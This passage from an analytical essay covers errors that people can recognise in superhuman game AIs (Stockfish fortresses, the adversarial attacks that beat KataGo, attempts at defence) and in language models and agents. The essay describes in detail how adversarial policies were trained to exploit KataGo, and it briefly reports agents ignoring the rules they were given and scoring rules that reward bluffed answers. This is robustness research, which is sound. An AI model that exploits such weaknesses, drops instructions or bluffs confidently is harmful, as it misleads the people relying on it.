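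The researchers used a quickly trained version of AlphaZero that was much weaker than the full one, so the 3.64% probably overstates the fault in the best programs. The improvement is still good evidence against the idea that computers can't, in principle, solve such positions, and Zahavy and colleagues conclude that there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem".

They also trained a team of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. This tests the earlier suggestion that a checker with different weaknesses can catch faults that identical copies share. In the quickly trained version, at least one of five players often found a solution that the team's main player had missed. Someone who knew the answers could have solved about 10% more of the fortress puzzles by picking the right player for each one. A practical rule that chose players without knowing the answers gained only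 about 3%, because it often failed to pick a player that had found the solution.

### Stockfish against Leela in 2025

Stockfish still had the fault in April 2025. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes a game against Leela in which Stockfish had a strong attack and evaluated the position as essentially a certain win. At move 47 Leela gave up its queen to close the position. Stockfish's queen and rooks then had no way in, and McShane writes that humans "can readily perceive what Stockfish could not". More than thirty moves later, Stockfish gave up a rook to break through, which McShane calls the only try. The fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

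Leela found the fortress in this game in advance and sacrificed its queen to reach it, which counts against the claim in the essay on Stockfish that Leela does no better on such positions. The claim may still hold for the positions the essay's author tried. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses and varied them by adding or removing pieces. The best Leela network did not solve all of them even after a million simulations. It sometimes barely searched the right move, or played it but misjudged the position.

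Newer networks may be better at evaluating fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which a network called CF-240M finds the only drawing move and correctly evaluates the fortress as a draw. According to the paper, the top engines that use minimax miss ideas like this one. But the position was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a network evaluates fortresses correctly.

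People also allow fortresses by mistake. In a junior tournament in 1970, Laszlo Hazai offered Arshak Petrosian his queen for a knight. Petrosian took the queen, Hazai sealed the position with his pawns, and they agreed to a draw. McShane notes that Petrosian could have won by delaying the capture. A fortress can be obvious once it is complete but hard for a good player to foresee a few moves earlier.

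### A wrong evaluation and a wrong move

An engine can misjudge a position badly and still play the best move. Some readers of Futility Closet tried the Penrose position on their chess programs, which evaluated it wrongly but still drew. Dann Corbit, writing in *Penrose Puzzle*, guessed that every strong engine would do the same.

To choose a move, an engine only needs to compare its options correctly. If it evaluates the position after each of White's king moves as 29 pawns too low, the error doesn't affect which king move it chooses. It will also avoid a pawn capture that frees Black's pieces if its search finds that the capture leads to something even worse, such as checkmate.

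If an engine misjudges a position but still plays a move that holds the draw, it hasn't blundered by the standard of perfect play. Many of the best-known visible engine mistakes are therefore errors of evaluation, which are weaker evidence that engines play visibly bad moves. Even the game of April 2025 doesn't settle whether they do. If White had a win before the queen sacrifice, Stockfish must have played a move that gave it up, but McShane doesn't identify one. A wrong evaluation matters much more to someone using the engine to study a position, because they rely on the evaluation itself.

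Sometimes the engine loses because of the misjudgement. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura, playing Black against Rybka, the top engine at the time, closed the position and offered sacrifices, and Rybka eventually lost. A contributor to the forum discussion *Chess position computers cannot solve* explains that Rybka's evaluation put it ahead, so it pushed its pawns to avoid a fifty-move draw, and its position then quickly collapsed.

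If an engine values a draw at 0 and a pawn push at +0.5, it will choose the push even when the push loses. A spectator who understands that the position is closed can see both the mistake and the reason for it, even if they would lose to the same engine in almost any other game.

A player who knows about the fault still has to reach a suitable position before using it to beat the engine. Zahavy and colleagues say that successes of this kind became rarer as engines improved. Nakamura later used similar tactics against a chess bot called Mittens, but only drew. People who attacked Go programs found a weakness that was much easier to exploit.

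### Errors against perfect play

Tablebases, unlike famous positions, can show how often engines make mistakes, but only in endings with few pieces. In positions with more pieces, researchers have to look for other signs of error. For example, one of the tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) checks whether an engine gives mirrored boards the same value.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on three- and four-piece endings. From nine types of ending, they used every distinct legal position in which the player to move could make the result worse. A move counted as a mistake only if it made the result worse, so Leela did not have to find the quickest win.

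The researchers tested a weak version of Leela's network, from early in training, and a strong one from much later. They tested each network both without search, where it chose the move it rated most probable, and with a search of 400 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play to a new position and evaluates that position. The results below are totals for the 20.6 million four-piece positions.

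| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions. It made none in the 54,000 three-piece positions. A search of 400 simulations is also very short, about a tenth of a second by Zahavy and colleagues' estimate for AlphaZero. In a serious game Leela would search for much longer, and an engine with access to a tablebase could look up the right move.

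Haque and colleagues didn't show the 714 mistakes to people, but their examples suggest that many would be hard to spot. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela ranked the drawing move highest and switched to a winning one only after about 12,000 simulations. The right and wrong moves put the king on neighbouring squares, and nothing obvious happens after either. In endings with a queen against a rook, the mistakes that remained after the search all came in positions where the result took many moves to appear. An endgame specialist might recognise some of the mistakes, but most players would probably need the tablebase.

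Without search, the strong network tended to make more mistakes at depths with fewer positions. The researchers suggest counting how often such positions occur in Leela's practice games to test more directly whether it plays badly in positions it has rarely encountered.

A second study, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), found mistakes that look much easier to see. It tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the winning positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. In the four sets retested with a search of up to 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

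The researchers examined positions where the weaker side had one pawn left. They note that human players usually don't miss a chance to capture it, because that leaves the opponent with only a king. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish without search spoiled 2,388 wins. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of those positions, compared with only 57.5% of the positions that Stockfish got right. From these figures, its error rate was about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it wasn't, so Stockfish was roughly five times as likely to go wrong when White could capture the pawn.

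Many of these mistakes would probably surprise a beginner, though some of the pawns may have been defended and so not free to take. The pattern is also less general than Sadmine and colleagues imply. They also find the share of mistakes with an attacked pawn worryingly high in endings with a queen and bishop, where it was 48.6% for Stockfish. But White was attacking the pawn in 52.6% of the positions that Stockfish got right, so mistakes were slightly less likely when the pawn was under attack. Stockfish also never plays a serious game without search. Its network is built to be fast, and the search is there to catch simple errors like these.

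Chess engines sometimes miss a forced checkmate. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, which has a long forced mate. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it. 92.5% of the search went to a tempting capture and only 7.4% to the check that starts the solution, which involves a sacrifice by a side already behind in material. The sacrifice looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate, so Leela did not search that line far enough. People also find the solution hard to discover, but they can check it move by move once they have it, so this mistake is better described as recognisable once explained than as easy to see.

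*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela also missed a shorter mate, a forced checkmate in five moves. It also reports that Leela's network struggles with zugzwang, where a player would be fine if they could pass but has to make a damaging move. Zugzwang is a standard part of endgame teaching, so a trained player would recognise many of these errors. In normal play, though, Leela's search usually corrects them.

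### Moves that only look like mistakes

Early engines often won despite playing moves that looked ugly to people. Those wins don't show that the moves were good, because an engine that calculates much better than its opponent can win despite a slightly bad move. Some of the ugly moves probably were mistakes, which people were right to dislike but too weak to punish. With a stronger engine, people can now check in many cases whether the move was a mistake.

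AlphaZero gives better examples of moves that were sound but looked wrong. In one game it was a pawn down after 18 moves but evaluated its compensation as more than enough. Five moves later, Stockfish 8 still had Black slightly ahead, by 0.38 of a pawn. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) credits AlphaZero with evaluating the coming endgame better. If so, even an engine far stronger than any human could mistake a good sacrifice for a poor one.

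The same thing happened in shogi, or Japanese chess. Yoshiharu Habu, one of its greatest players, said that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory and apparently into danger, but stayed in control. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote him in *AlphaZero*, along with Sadler, who said that traditional chess engines "make few obvious mistakes" but can drift in positions they can't resolve by calculation. This drift is hard for a person to pin down because no single move has to look bad.

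People should therefore trust their own judgement much more about a fortress than about a sacrifice. Players have good grounds to overrule the engine if they can show that the enemy pieces have no way in, but not if they merely dislike giving up a pawn.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that experts can follow most of AlphaZero's play. According to the essay, incomprehensible moves are rare, and many of them make sense after an expert has played through a few variations. The essay gives no count, and its standard is low, since an expert only has to explain why a move is a serious candidate, not why it is better than the alternatives. An expert could do that for every move in a game and still not know which one was the mistake.

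AlphaZero made some mistakes. According to the essay, it lost 5 of 600 games as White and 19 of 600 as Black against Stockfish, or 2% altogether. The number of games fits the twelve 100-game matches that Silver and colleagues started from popular human openings in 2017. In a separate 100-game match that year, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In the main 1,000-game match of the 2018 evaluation, it won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 57.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points.

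If perfect play from the openings leads to a draw, AlphaZero must have made at least one move that changed the result in each of its 24 losses. It could have made many more mistakes, because two errors can cancel out in a drawn game, and the score doesn't reflect errors that Stockfish failed to exploit. The results also can't show whether a grandmaster could have identified the losing moves without an engine.

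## How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

It is unclear from AlphaZero's lost games whether a grandmaster could have found its mistakes without an engine, but some losses by the Go program KataGo are much clearer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it won more than 97% of their games. KataGo was searching deeply enough to be far stronger than any person. Yet the expert player on the research team judged that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the moves that would have saved KataGo.

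In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is normally alive, meaning the opponent can't capture it, because they would have to fill both spaces at once. A group that can no longer avoid capture is dead, though players often leave dead stones on the board until the end. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

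### How KataGo loses the ring

Wang and colleagues call their strategy the cyclic attack, because KataGo loses a large group that forms a ring. In one game they analyse in detail, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board, which was dead by normal standards. KataGo played around this group, and its surrounding stones gradually joined into a ring.

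From move 74, the attacker built a second wall outside the ring over more than 100 moves. The ring was then caught between the attacker's stones inside and outside it. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, and after that it could not prevent the capture.

In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until very late. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring, when it is too late to prevent the capture.

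People seem able to recognise this mistake on sight. They only need to notice that the ring is running out of liberties and has no safe group to connect to, which doesn't require calculating a long line of moves. "A few months" is an expert's estimate, though, not the result of testing novices on such positions.

### A weak program trained against one opponent

KataGo, like AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the positions where it was the attacker's turn. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but could not inspect the network's parameters. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-trained program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network.

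The attacker started with a random network, which would have lost every game to the full KataGo and learned little from the losses. It therefore practised first against an early version of KataGo that did not search. Each time the attacker won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or let KataGo search further. By the end KataGo was using 131,072 visits per move, which are roughly equivalent to the simulations in Leela's search.

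The attacker took much less computing to train than KataGo, the program it beats. Its training took about 2,223 days on one standard graphics processor, compared with at least 15,881 days for KataGo, or 14.0% as much. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by several of the same researchers, raises the estimate for KataGo to 21,681 days, which lowers the share to 10%.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman with little more than 128 visits. Even with ten million visits, which take over an hour on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

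The attacker itself plays badly. A co-author who is a Go novice beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, around the level of a novice. It searched as though every opponent were KataGo, so it might have done slightly better if it could have predicted human replies.

So novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. If we converted the attacker's 97.3% score into a rating difference, it would be

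400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 623 points

above KataGo, and the novice would have to be higher still. The cycle also counts against the suggestion that games like Go have few such loops among very skilled players. That may be true of strategies that arise in ordinary play, but it doesn't protect a strong program from a weak strategy designed to beat it.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given a nine-stone handicap would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine.

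Pelrine describes first setting up a group for the program to surround, then enclosing the program's ring from outside, and finally making sure of the capture before the program defends. He must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. This takes skill, so not every beginner could win with the attack. But it is a general plan rather than a memorised list of moves, and Pelrine used it against both KataGo and an independent program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move.

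The attacking program won far less often against opponents it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. With so few wins, the attacking program's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo.

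These low rates are still far too high for a novice. Even if the attacker were only 1,500 Elo points weaker than Leela Zero in ordinary play, which is a very generous assumption, its expected score per game would be 1/(1 + 10^(1500/400)), or about one in 5,600. It would then be expected to win about 0.02 of 132 games, but it won eight. The wins are good evidence that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share a weakness with KataGo.

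The rates are a poor measure of how serious that weakness is, because the attacker kept predicting KataGo's replies while its opponents made different ones. Pelrine, who could adjust to his opponent, beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### An earlier attack and the scoring rules

The cyclic attack was the team's second. The first won on a technicality, so some people doubted that KataGo had made a mistake.

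In that attack, the attacking program took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones through the rest, where KataGo was much stronger. Two human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them, and give KataGo nearly the whole board. But the researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go because they don't require players to agree on which stones are dead. Under these rules, a player gets no points for an empty area that also borders enemy stones, even hopeless ones, unless the surrounding groups are provably safe. When KataGo passed, the attacking program passed too and won on the score.

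Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of its games to this attack, which used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. On average, it predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points, but it lost by 86.3.

A person used to ordinary scoring might have passed in the same position, so some people suspected that KataGo had learned to play like a human or had been configured to. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features for human play, and that KataGo lost under the rules it was "both trained and configured to use". Its network receives the rules as part of its input. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that these exact rules made up only a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting nearly identical rules, but no other set of rules was more common.

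KataGo made a mistake by passing under the rules in use. The same pass would have been sensible under human rules, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a mistake. I think the reply is right by the standard it uses, but the passing attack is weak evidence about superhuman play whichever side is right. KataGo without search is only about as strong as a weak professional, and the attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on the scoring method, because the attacker captures the ring and takes it off the board.

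The researchers blocked the passing attack with a hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. But the rule created a new visible mistake. In a seki, a kind of standoff, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave it alone. When the patched program ran out of other moves, it had to play in the seki. In one position, this turned an 8.5-point win into a 25.5-point loss.

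### Why practice did not correct the fault

Wu suggested a reason why KataGo misjudges the ring. Its convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, until it covers the whole board. Around a ring, the information can come back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times and judge the ring to be much safer than it is.

Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a real position so that the ring had a gap. This changed the score by at most a point and left the best move the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The closed ring itself therefore seems to cause the misjudgement. This fits Wu's explanation but doesn't prove that the network miscounts liberties.

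Rings are rare in normal Go, so self-play gave KataGo few chances to learn about them and correct its error. When one did appear, the same network played both sides. If the network judged the ring safe, neither side would have had much reason to surround it. The ring's owner would then usually have kept it, which would have reinforced the error.

The fault also had very little effect in ordinary games, much like Stockfish's misjudgement of fortresses. But an opponent who knows about the fault can try to create a ring in every game.

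Self-play removes weaknesses that the program itself comes across, so Wang and colleagues expected the remaining ones to be hard to find. They also report that an early, weak version of KataGo resisted one stage of the attack better than later versions did. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The later, stronger versions played more efficiently and left out those moves, so they lost this accidental protection.

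Search might have caught the error, since it looks at what happens next. KataGo's search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

V + α × P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the average evaluation of the positions examined after that move, and P is the probability that the network gives the move. N is the number of visits so far to all the moves, n is the number to this one, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The network supplies both P and the evaluations behind V. If it wrongly rates the ring as safe, it has little reason to suggest a rescue, and other moves keep getting good evaluations. Search tends to spend its visits on those other moves.

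More visits do help. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made its losing move with 1,600. But the attacker had also learned to set deeper traps. The decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves before when it used ten million visits. Given a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

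### Three attempts at a defence

The cyclic attack takes only a few minutes to explain to a novice. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of teaching KataGo to defend against it. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the defended program.

In December 2022 Wu began the first defence, starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-picked positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but in May 2023, after more training, it won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that won 65% of its games against the network of December 2023. Wu added positions from that attack too, which cut its win rate to 3%. The researchers then trained a third attacker, which builds a larger ring and won 75% of its games against the network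 of May 2024. This extra training used less than 1% as much computing as the network had needed.

They also found a different fault in the December 2023 network, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a line of play that depends on taking one back. But the attacker has arranged the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker then uses the space to bring a dead group back to life. A person would avoid this by not offering the stones.

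For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In each round KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every attacker it had met, but a new attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo, as the defended network lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from.

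For the last defence, the researchers tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and it reached about the level of the best professionals. The original attacker still won 2.5% of games against it without further training, and a retrained attacker won 78%.

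| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
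| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the computing used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The figure for the vision transformer is very high because it includes this earlier training, while the network's own training was short. The attacker's extra training alone took about 73% as much computing as training the network, so this attack took much more computing relative to its target's training than the others did.

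The defences made KataGo harder to beat. One attacker won 81% of its games against the network from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. But KataGo seems to learn each version of the ring separately, whereas people find them all about equally easy to defend against. The versions differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside.

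The vision transformer has the same weakness, so the use of a convolutional network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails badly on groups that form rings. However, the transformer they attacked had 16 layers, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would not have the weakness.

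The newest network in the study dates from May 2024, and KataGo's developers had already begun releasing a larger, stronger kind that the researchers did not attack. We therefore can't infer from the study's win rates how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026.

Pelrine repeated several of the new attacks by hand. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he failed more than 20 times before winning with one version of the ring, but only twice before beating the same network with the larger ring. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo was not searching ahead, and failed when it searched with 256 or 512 visits. Some of these attacks are therefore much easier for people to carry out than others, though all are easy to defend against.

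The vision transformer also had a more familiar weakness in joseki. *Vision transformer*, on the same website, describes three games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, then lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the flying dagger, a complicated joseki. It won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid that sequence. Redmond had suspected AlphaGo of similar trouble with joseki, and KataGo's developers had trained it on hand-made positions to correct the same weakness.

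### Did people find the mistake, or did a machine?

KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to play and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program did. If a program took a million games to find the fault, we might doubt that people could see it.

But finding a weakness is harder than recognising a mistake. To find this one, somebody had to think of building an odd shape that rarely occurs, and then keep playing while far behind. An observer can recognise the mistake just by looking at the board when the ring is short of liberties, however the position came about.

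*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes a test in which an all-knowing observer picks a moment in the game and asks a person of ordinary skill to take over from the program, without saying what is wrong. The program fails if the person would reliably and deliberately do much better. The researchers say that an amateur could defend against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time", usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. The test is somewhat easier than noticing the mistake unaided, because being asked to take over is a hint that something is wrong, but the person still has to find the right move without help.

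The search matters more for efficiency. Before the attack was known, people could not have predicted that KataGo would lose its rings, though they would have recognised the error afterwards. Now they can predict it, at least for the versions the researchers attacked. KataGo was therefore not efficient relative to people who knew about the attack, but it may have looked efficient to everyone else.

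People had found other faults without any machine search. Go programs often misjudge ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and each side has only one sensible move at a time. The ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. KataGo avoids most of these errors because its developers wrote separate code to read ladders and gave the result to the network.

Michael Dennis, one of the co-authors, built another example by hand, and it inspired the project. Black has a row of separate groups and can win by following a simple rule: if White plays between two of the groups, connect those two, and otherwise connect any pair. Once all the groups are connected, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The position would never come up in a real game, but a person could design it and see the right moves without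 a computer.

### Would people do any better?

Humans may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found, because nobody can search for them in the same way. The attacker played about a million games against a fixed copy of KataGo that learned nothing from them. A human playing one game an hour without a break would need more than a century to play that many, and their play would change over that time. If researchers could play a million games against a frozen copy of a champion's mind, they might find a silly strategy that always beat it.

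This is a fair objection to the claim that the attack proves people are more reliable than machines, since we don't know what such an experiment would find. But the objection doesn't excuse KataGo's moves, because a mistake can be obvious to people even if they make other mistakes that would be obvious to someone else.

Pelrine beat the same bot repeatedly because it did not learn between games. A human who had lost a ring would probably watch the next one closely, and would recognise a larger ring as the same problem. KataGo needed new training, and even then it lost to the larger ring. People's advantage here seems to come mostly from learning a general lesson from a few examples, rather than from being better at Go.

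### Whether the word "superhuman" still fits

Tseng and colleagues cite a LessWrong post whose title says that there are probably no superhuman Go AIs, because strong human players beat the strongest ones. That is reasonable if "superhuman" means able to beat every human who is trying to win by any legal means. Pelrine's wins were legal, and he played on an ordinary server.

KataGo is still superhuman on average, though not in every position. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points stronger than the top human player, and almost everyone who doesn't use an attack of this kind will lose to it.

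Even "on average" depends on who is playing. Suppose that KataGo scores 99% against ordinary professionals and 10% against people who know the attack. If the share of such people among its opponents is a, its average score is

0.99 × (1 − a) + 0.10 × a.

If one in a hundred opponents uses the attack, KataGo still scores 98%. Its score falls to 50% only when about 55% of its opponents use the attack. The weakness would hardly matter to most KataGo users, but for someone who had bet money on KataGo against an opponent chosen by the other side, the relevant figure would be its 10% score against attackers.

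## Easy tasks that strong language models and agents get wrong

Researchers found KataGo's weakness only after they trained a program to look for one. Language models' mistakes are easier to find. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The leading models of 2024 could write working software, but they often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's.

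### Letters hidden inside tokens

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that software cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives the language model a number for each one. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers, none of which shows how its token is spelt.

The letters aren't necessarily lost, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is just the sum of the counts for its tokens:

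r's in "strawberry" = 1 in "str" + 0 in "aw" + 2 in "berry" = 3.

A model has a fixed list of tokens, so it could in principle learn how many r's each one contains and add them up. Tokens seem to explain only part of the difficulty of counting letters. *CharBench* (2025) found that models' success at counting a letter depended strongly on how many times it occurred, and less on how the word was split into tokens. Tokens mattered more when a model had to give a letter's position in the word.

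Some small models hardly seem to count at all. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same number nearly every time, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

The best models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they still got slight variations wrong in November 2025. Adding an extra r to the word, along with a distracting parenthesis, made Gemini miscount. The paper also gives signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, they fixed the well-known mistake without fully correcting the weakness behind it. The paper's examples come from a few deliberate attempts to make models fail, so they don't show how often ordinary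 users would have met the problem. A model that can run code can avoid it, because a one-line program counts letters reliably.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the farmer instead has just one goat and the boat has room for both, a person sees that they can row across together. A model trained on many copies of the original puzzle may still propose unnecessary trips back and forth.

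*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that kept the familiar pattern but changed the correct answer. Models repeatedly answered the variants with the original puzzles' solutions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared models with people and found that the format of a riddle can lead models to use the wrong strategy. It doesn't establish which features of the format cause this, or whether more training would fix it.

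Strong models also make mistakes in school arithmetic. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a problem about how many six-seat buses are needed for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The answer is exactly 67 × 66 / 6 = 737. Claude calculated this correctly, then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. It probably picked up this habit from textbook problems about buses, which often leave a remainder. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, Claude made this error 20% of the time.

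When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Anyone who knew this could have beaten them by always choosing the other event. So the models were not efficient relative to humans on these questions, just as Stockfish is not efficient in fortress positions.

The SimpleBench benchmark collects trick questions of this kind, along with questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, which its creators meant to be fairly easy for people but hard for the models of the time. In an older edition of the results in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. SimpleBench has since recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable, compared with 83.7%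 for people.

The remaining gap of 1.8 points is too small to mean much. With 213 questions, the uncertainty in a score of 81.9% is about

√(0.819 × 0.181 / 213) ≈ 2.6 percentage points,

and the human figure comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions. They also got about one in six wrong, so not every question is as easy as the farmer and his goat.

### Details that get lost in long tasks

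An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program, receives the result and chooses the next action. The software around the model, called its harness, feeds it information, manages its memory and carries out its actions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. Engineers call the second method compaction.

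Suppose a user begins by telling an agent never to email a certain customer, and the instruction has a 98% chance of surviving each time the agent summarizes its context. After 30 summaries, the chance that the agent still has the instruction is 0.98^30, or about 55%. If it then emails the customer, the user will see the mistake at once.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to write a research paper. The agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore ideas before choosing one, but later ignored them. One agent never used the paid credit for its best reviewing tool. Both finished papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so a conference would have rejected them without review.

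A bug in the harness may have caused some of these failures. It forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each time the agent lost some of what it had accumulated. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because the agent with far fewer restarts failed in the same ways.

### Confident answers without a check

A model can produce a fluent answer even when it lacks the facts. If a user asks for the birth year of an obscure painter, the model may give the wrong year when it could have looked it up or answered "I don't know." The user can find the mistake in seconds by checking an encyclopedia, but can't detect it from the answer alone.

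Some scoring rules encourage guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess 10% of the others correctly. If it admits ignorance on the other 40, it gets 60 right. If it guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which covers a test of short factual questions, describes two ways to score these results. Epoch counts the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, so guessing raises the score from 60% to 64%. Google takes the harmonic mean of that share and the share correct among the questions attempted:

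without guessing: 2 × 0.60 × 1.00 / (0.60 + 1.00) = 0.75

with guessing: 2 × 0.64 × 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.64.

Google's scoring rule discourages guessing. Epoch prefers its own measure because it is easier to interpret, and since August 2026 it has instructed models not to abstain. That is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but training a model to maximise such a score would teach it to bluff when it doesn't know the answer.

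A model could avoid many of these errors if it knew which answers to check. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed. It measures calibration separately, since an agent that is equally confident about every task can be well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. The most accurate of the 15 agents solved 80.0% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 on discrimination, where chance is 0.50.

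Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has stagnated or, in some cases, worsened. This supports FS in the earlier argument about overconfidence, because lowering every estimate by the same amount is much easier than learning where the errors are.

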